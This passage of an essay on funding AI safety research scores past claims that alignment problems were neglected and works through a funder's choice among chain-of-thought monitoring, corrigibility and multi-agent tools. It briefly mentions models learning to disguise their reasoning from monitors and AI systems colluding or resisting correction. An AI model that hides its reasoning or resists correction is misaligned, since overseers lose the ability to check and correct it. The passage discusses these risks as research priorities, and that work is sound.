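Neither Critch's list nor Hendrycks and Woodside's includes evaluations or AI control. Critch deliberately considered only areas where groups of people were already writing up results. This made the areas easier to judge, but it excluded any problem that nobody had started on. Emergent misalignment, for example, came from a surprising experiment and became an active agenda within about a year. A funder who had committed all their money to areas judged neglected in 2022 could not have funded it.

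Closures are harder to interpret than new agendas. The annual review splits and merges its entries between editions, so tracking researchers is more reliable than tracking its headings. In two cases where a group closed, at least one of its leaders stayed in the field. McAleese's list records Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University as closed in 2024, but Bowman now leads a team at Anthropic that evaluates alignment. OpenAI's Superalignment team has no named successor at OpenAI, according to Arb Research, but its former co-lead Jan Leike runs an alignment team at Anthropic.

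The smallest agendas are more fragile. Arb Research names only Abram Demski under tiling agents, the study of how an AI could modify itself without losing its goals. If he took another job, the agenda might end at once, and that would be very weak evidence about whether the problem was worth solving.

### Right about effort, right about value

The table scores the main claims on effort and value separately.

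| Claim | Right about effort? | Right about value? |
|---|---|---|
| Critch: interpretability is neglected but won't be for long | yes | mixed, with disappointing results from SAEs |
| Critch: preference learning isn't neglected and helps little | yes | disputed |
| Critch: agent foundations will stay neglected | yes, and effort has probably fallen | unknown |
| Critch: multi-agent learning won't be neglected by 2030 | perhaps for the whole field, not for its safety work | unknown |
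| Hendrycks and Woodside: honest AI is neglected but won't be for long | yes | promising, but detectors are hard to evaluate |
| Hendrycks and Woodside: power-averseness is neglected | yes | untested |
| Hendrycks and Woodside: transparency isn't neglected and is hard | yes, if all research on it counts | partly |
| AE Studio: empathy-like training is neglected | probably | early results, from its inventors only |
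| McAleese: 484 technical researchers by 2025 | about a fifth too low | made no such claim |

The claims about effort were mostly accurate, but making them took little skill. The technical field was so small in 2022 that calling a randomly chosen alignment problem neglected would usually have been correct.

Claims about the value of working on a problem would be far more useful to a funder than claims about how much effort it receives, but it is still unclear whether most of them were right. Testing some would require AI systems that don't exist yet, and testing others would have required researchers who never took up the work. A person's record of judging effort accurately is therefore a poor reason to trust their next claim about value.

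A looser search for past successes would have made judgments of neglect look more accurate. Suppose that people called 20 problems neglected in 2020, and that five of them grew into well-known fields while the other 15 came to nothing. Someone who starts from today's well-known fields and asks whether each was called neglected in 2020 will count five successes out of five, when the true rate is five out of 20. The only protection against this survivorship bias is to start from the old lists and follow every entry. Even then, some bias may remain, because the lists that people still read may be better than the ones they have forgotten.

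### Claims that recruit people

A claim of neglect can also become false because it draws people to the problem. Critch did not expect academic work on agent foundations to grow much, but said that posts like his might change that. He also hoped to draw machine learning researchers towards human–robot interaction, and thought there was a more than 1 per cent chance of a large shift if 100 more researchers made it their goal.

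Suppose ten people work on an agenda, and a popular post persuades 90 more to join at the same time. Under logarithmic returns, the first recruit alone would have added k ln(11/10), or about 0.095k. All 90 together add k ln(100/10), or about 2.3k, which is about 0.026k each. On average, each recruit therefore does a little over a quarter of the good they expected from reading the post, even though its headcount was correct when it was published.

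Anyone scoring a post that calls a problem neglected should use the headcount from before the post appeared. A forecast that a problem will stay neglected is harder to score, because the forecaster may be trying to prevent it from coming true. It helps if the forecaster says how many more people could usefully work on the problem. If a forecaster writes "This agenda has ten people and could use twenty more," readers know when to stop joining and can check the claim later.

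## Combining the measures in one decision

Suppose a funder can pay for five more alignment researchers and has narrowed the choice to three areas.

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. It works only while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and training can teach a model to disguise its reasoning. Corrigibility means that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown. The third area, tools for aligning multiple AI systems, includes ways to test and audit systems that interact, for instance to detect collusion.

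### The effort in each area

Arb Research gives a range of FTEs and a list of outputs for each area. The central estimates below are the rounded geometric means of the ranges.

| Area | FTEs | Central estimate | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | 32 | 17 |
| Corrigibility | 2–20 | 6 | 19 |
| Multi-agent tools | 10–15 | 12 | 12 |

The corrigibility row is the sum of two entries of 1 to 10 FTEs each. No researcher is named in both entries, so adding them probably doesn't double-count people, though one author, Seth Herd, has outputs in both. At least three outputs in the second entry are about cryptography or hidden backdoors in models, so 20 FTEs is probably too high.

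The range for multi-agent tools looks too narrow for such a quick review, especially since most of the people listed for these tools also work on multi-agent theory.

### Where expert ratings help

O'Brien and colleagues asked about six multi-agent topics in their expert survey, and all six ranked in the top 18. The closest match to the funder's third area is multi-agent metrics and evaluations, which seven people rated at 4.43 for importance and 4.14 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues also recommended multi-agent testbeds to funders with under $10 million to spend over two years.

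The survey had no item for corrigibility or chain-of-thought monitoring. It described its fourth-ranked topic, oversight and monitoring of AI agents, as tracking what agents do, which, unlike chain-of-thought monitoring, is possible without seeing their reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models raised new challenges after the survey closed.

The ratings are a reason to take multi-agent tools seriously, but they aren't enough to rank the three areas because they cover only one. All the importance and tractability figures in the next table are therefore assumptions, chosen to illustrate the method. Importance is the share of the total risk of an AI catastrophe that a full solution would remove. Tractability is the share of the problem that each doubling of effort would solve.

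| Area | Importance: low, central, high | Tractability: low, central, high |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 2.5%, 5%, 10% | 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Corrigibility | 5%, 10%, 20% | 0.5%, 2%, 4% |
| Multi-agent tools | 2.5%, 5%, 10% | 2.5%, 5%, 10% |

Monitoring scores highest on tractability because researchers can test a monitor on existing models within days. Corrigibility scores highest on importance because it would limit the damage from many other mistakes, but lowest on tractability because some theorists see no promising way to start.

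### Keeping the headcount out of the other scores

The funder should settle these figures before looking at the headcounts. Suppose someone thinks that corrigibility must have easy discoveries left because hardly anyone works on it, and so triples its tractability to 6 per cent. This triples the score because the area is small, and dividing by its six researchers then rewards it again for the same reason. If raters adjusted every area's tractability in inverse proportion to its headcount, they would in effect divide by the headcount squared. Corrigibility's advantage over monitoring from size alone would grow from about 5 times to 28 times.

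Asking about a fixed sum, like the $10 million in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, can cause the same error. At an assumed $250,000 per researcher per year, $10 million would pay for 20 people for two years. Adding them would amount to 2.1 doublings of effort in corrigibility, 1.4 in multi-agent tools and 0.7 in monitoring. If respondents expected the money to produce the same progress in all three areas, they would give them identical ratings, even though monitoring would be three times as tractable per doubling as corrigibility.

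The funder can avoid this by asking raters about a proportional increase in effort, and can also show them a description of each area without staff numbers.

If the funder wants to lower a tractability estimate because few people have taken up the problem, it should do so once, in writing, after the raters have answered.

### Whether the ranking survives

Each score below is importance times tractability, divided by effort. The low score uses the lowest importance and tractability and the highest headcount, and the high score does the opposite.

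| Area | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 0.13 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Corrigibility | 0.13 | 3.3 | 40 |
| Multi-agent tools | 0.42 | 2.1 | 10 |

The ranking changes between the low, central and high figures. Corrigibility ranks first on the central figures, but multi-agent tools rank first on the low ones. Monitoring rises from last on the central figures to second on the high ones.

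These scores also exaggerate the advantage of a very small area, because they describe an infinitely small addition and five people would nearly double the effort on corrigibility. Under logarithmic returns, the exact gain is

> importance × tractability × log₂((n + 5) ÷ n)

In units of 0.01 per cent of the total risk, the central gains are 17.5 for corrigibility, 12.6 for multi-agent tools and 10.5 for monitoring. Corrigibility's lead over multi-agent tools has shrunk from 60 per cent to about 40 per cent.

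The inputs for an area are unlikely to all be at their worst or best at once. A fairer test treats the inputs as independent and gives each low and high value a 25 per cent chance and each central value a 50 per cent chance. Corrigibility then ranks first 43 per cent of the time, multi-agent tools 29 per cent and monitoring 28 per cent. Corrigibility is therefore the best single choice, although there is a 57 per cent chance that one of the other two should rank first.

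If the funder measured effort by listed outputs instead of people, the order would reverse, with monitoring scoring 2.9, multi-agent tools 2.1 and corrigibility 1.1. Headcount is the better measure here because many of the corrigibility outputs are blog posts and some are barely about corrigibility.

### What better information would be worth

With the other inputs at their central values, corrigibility loses first place if its tractability is below about 1.4 per cent per doubling or if more than nine people already work on it. It also loses first place if monitoring has fewer than 18 researchers. Multi-agent tools would rank first if they had only six researchers, which is outside the published range but possible because of the overlap in staff.

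The funder can choose which fact to check by estimating how likely each one is to change the decision and how much the change would add. Averaged over all the possible values, five researchers would contribute 23.2 units in corrigibility, 17.0 in monitoring and 15.9 in multi-agent tools. If the funder learned that monitoring has only ten researchers, the expected contribution of five more there would rise to 37.0 units, and moving the posts from corrigibility to monitoring would add 13.8 units. There is a 25 per cent chance of this, so checking how many researchers monitoring has is worth about 3.5 units on average.

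| What the funder could learn | Expected gain, in units | Share of 23.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount in monitoring | 3.5 | 15% |
| Tractability of corrigibility | 2.9 | 12% |
| Headcount in corrigibility | 2.3 | 10% |
| Importance of monitoring | 1.8 | 8% |
| Importance of corrigibility | 1.7 | 7% |
| Headcount in multi-agent tools, if 10–15 is right | 0 | 0% |

The most useful fact, how much time researchers spend on the problem, is also one of the easiest to check. Fifteen per cent of five researchers' work is about nine months of one person's time each year, or nearly $190,000 at the assumed cost. An assistant could spend two weeks asking the people listed by Arb Research how many colleagues they have and how they divide their time.

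The main obstacle is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fund much of this work and may not answer. Suppose the count correctly identifies a ten-person area 80 per cent of the time and mistakes a larger area for a ten-person one 10 per cent of the time. Its value then falls to about 1.8 units, which would still easily justify two weeks' work.

This result depends on the assumed ranges. If the high estimate of corrigibility's tractability were 8 per cent instead of 4, its expected gain would rise from 23 to 34 units, even though the central estimate hadn't changed. Counting the monitoring researchers would then be worth only 0.7 units, and testing the tractability of corrigibility would be the better use of time. Since one optimistic number can make this much difference, the funder should ask for evidence behind the high estimates in particular, or they will tend to favour the areas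 people know least about.

### People who join later

The calculation so far uses today's headcounts. Stephen McAleese estimates that the technical field is growing by 21 per cent a year. At that rate, an area with 20 FTEs would have about 35 in three years. If all three areas grow at that rate and the results matter in three years, the five researchers' contribution falls by roughly 36 to 42 per cent in each area, and corrigibility still ranks first.

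Uneven growth is more likely to change the order. Suppose a striking result draws people to corrigibility, as one did to emergent misalignment, and the area has 50 researchers in three years, while the other two areas grow at the ordinary rate. Five more researchers would then add 2.8 units in corrigibility, compared with 7.6 in multi-agent tools. Without the boom, they would add 11.1 units in corrigibility. The funder should therefore prefer corrigibility unless the chance of a boom is above about 42 per cent.

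Monitoring looks more likely to attract people without the funder's help, because companies can use it on the models they already sell. If the number of researchers doubled every year, it would reach 256 in three years, and five more would then add 1.4 units. But companies might lose interest if models stopped writing their reasoning in a form people can read.

The funder should also ask where the five recruits would come from. If they left jobs in chain-of-thought monitoring, that area would shrink from 32 researchers to 27 and lose 12.3 units of progress. Moving them to corrigibility would then produce a net gain of only 5.2 units instead of 17.5. Recruiting people from outside alignment, or people who would otherwise leave it, could matter more than choosing the right area.

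### How funders say they weigh neglect

Coefficient Giving treats neglect as one of several considerations. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a placement with the funder's technical AI safety team. Participants interview outside experts to help them write up the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects, and they encourage potential grantees to take up "important neglected work". These tasks are part of active grantmaking, in which staff look for projects themselves. The listed work on incoming proposals doesn't mention the three factors, though staff may still consider them.

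This description doesn't say how the factors are weighted. The UK AI Security Institute is similarly vague when it says it favours areas it thinks the safety community underrates. An applicant can't tell from either statement whether it matters if an area has ten researchers or twenty.

In practice, large funders divide their money among research areas. O'Brien and colleagues report that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend $40 million across 21 areas in a call for proposals that closed in April 2025. An even split would have given each about $1.9 million. An open call also lets funders consider the quality of the proposals when dividing the money, which they cannot do by scoring whole areas.

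### One score, a portfolio or a minimum

For a small grant, it is reasonable to rank the areas by a single score and fund the first. On the central figures, the best split of five researchers is four in corrigibility and one in multi-agent tools, but this beats putting all five in corrigibility by less than 1 per cent. The split isn't worth making if it would leave one person without colleagues.

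If the funder has 50 posts to fill, the best division on the same figures is about 21 in monitoring, 15 in corrigibility and 14 in multi-agent tools. This would achieve 56 per cent more than putting all 50 in corrigibility, where they would soon use up the best opportunities. Monitoring came last when there were five posts but gets the largest share of 50, so a ranking made for a small grant can be quite misleading for a large one.

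Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason to diversify. A funder who wants to maximise expected benefit should put a small grant where that benefit is highest, even if the choice is only 43 per cent likely to be right. Spreading the money makes more sense if the funder can use the first results to redirect later grants.

A third approach is to guarantee a minimum level of effort against each serious threat model and use scores only to allocate the remaining effort. This is reasonable when the threats are separate and it takes years to train people who could respond. Corrigibility fits this description fairly well. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety matches only six agendas to it, compared with 26 for AI systems that fool human supervisors. Both monitoring and multi-agent tools address the latter problem.

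The minimum depends heavily on which list of threats the funder uses. None of the 13 problems in that review is specifically about harm from many AI systems interacting, so a minimum for each would not guarantee support for multi-agent work in its own right. But it would require the funder to support work on incomprehensibly complex plans, a problem that has no research agendas and may not be well-posed.

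Setting a minimum for each area can also reduce how much the new posts achieve. Suppose the funder wants at least ten researchers in each of the three areas. Corrigibility needs four more, which leaves one post for multi-agent tools. This is also the best division under the central figures. But if each doubling of effort solves only 0.5 per cent of the corrigibility problem, it achieves about half as much as putting all five in multi-agent tools.

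On these assumptions, the funder should count the monitoring researchers before hiring anyone. If there are only about ten, all five posts should go to monitoring. Otherwise, four should go to corrigibility and one to multi-agent tools, provided four candidates have a credible plan for making progress on corrigibility. If only two do, the funder should hire those two and use the other three posts for multi-agent tools.
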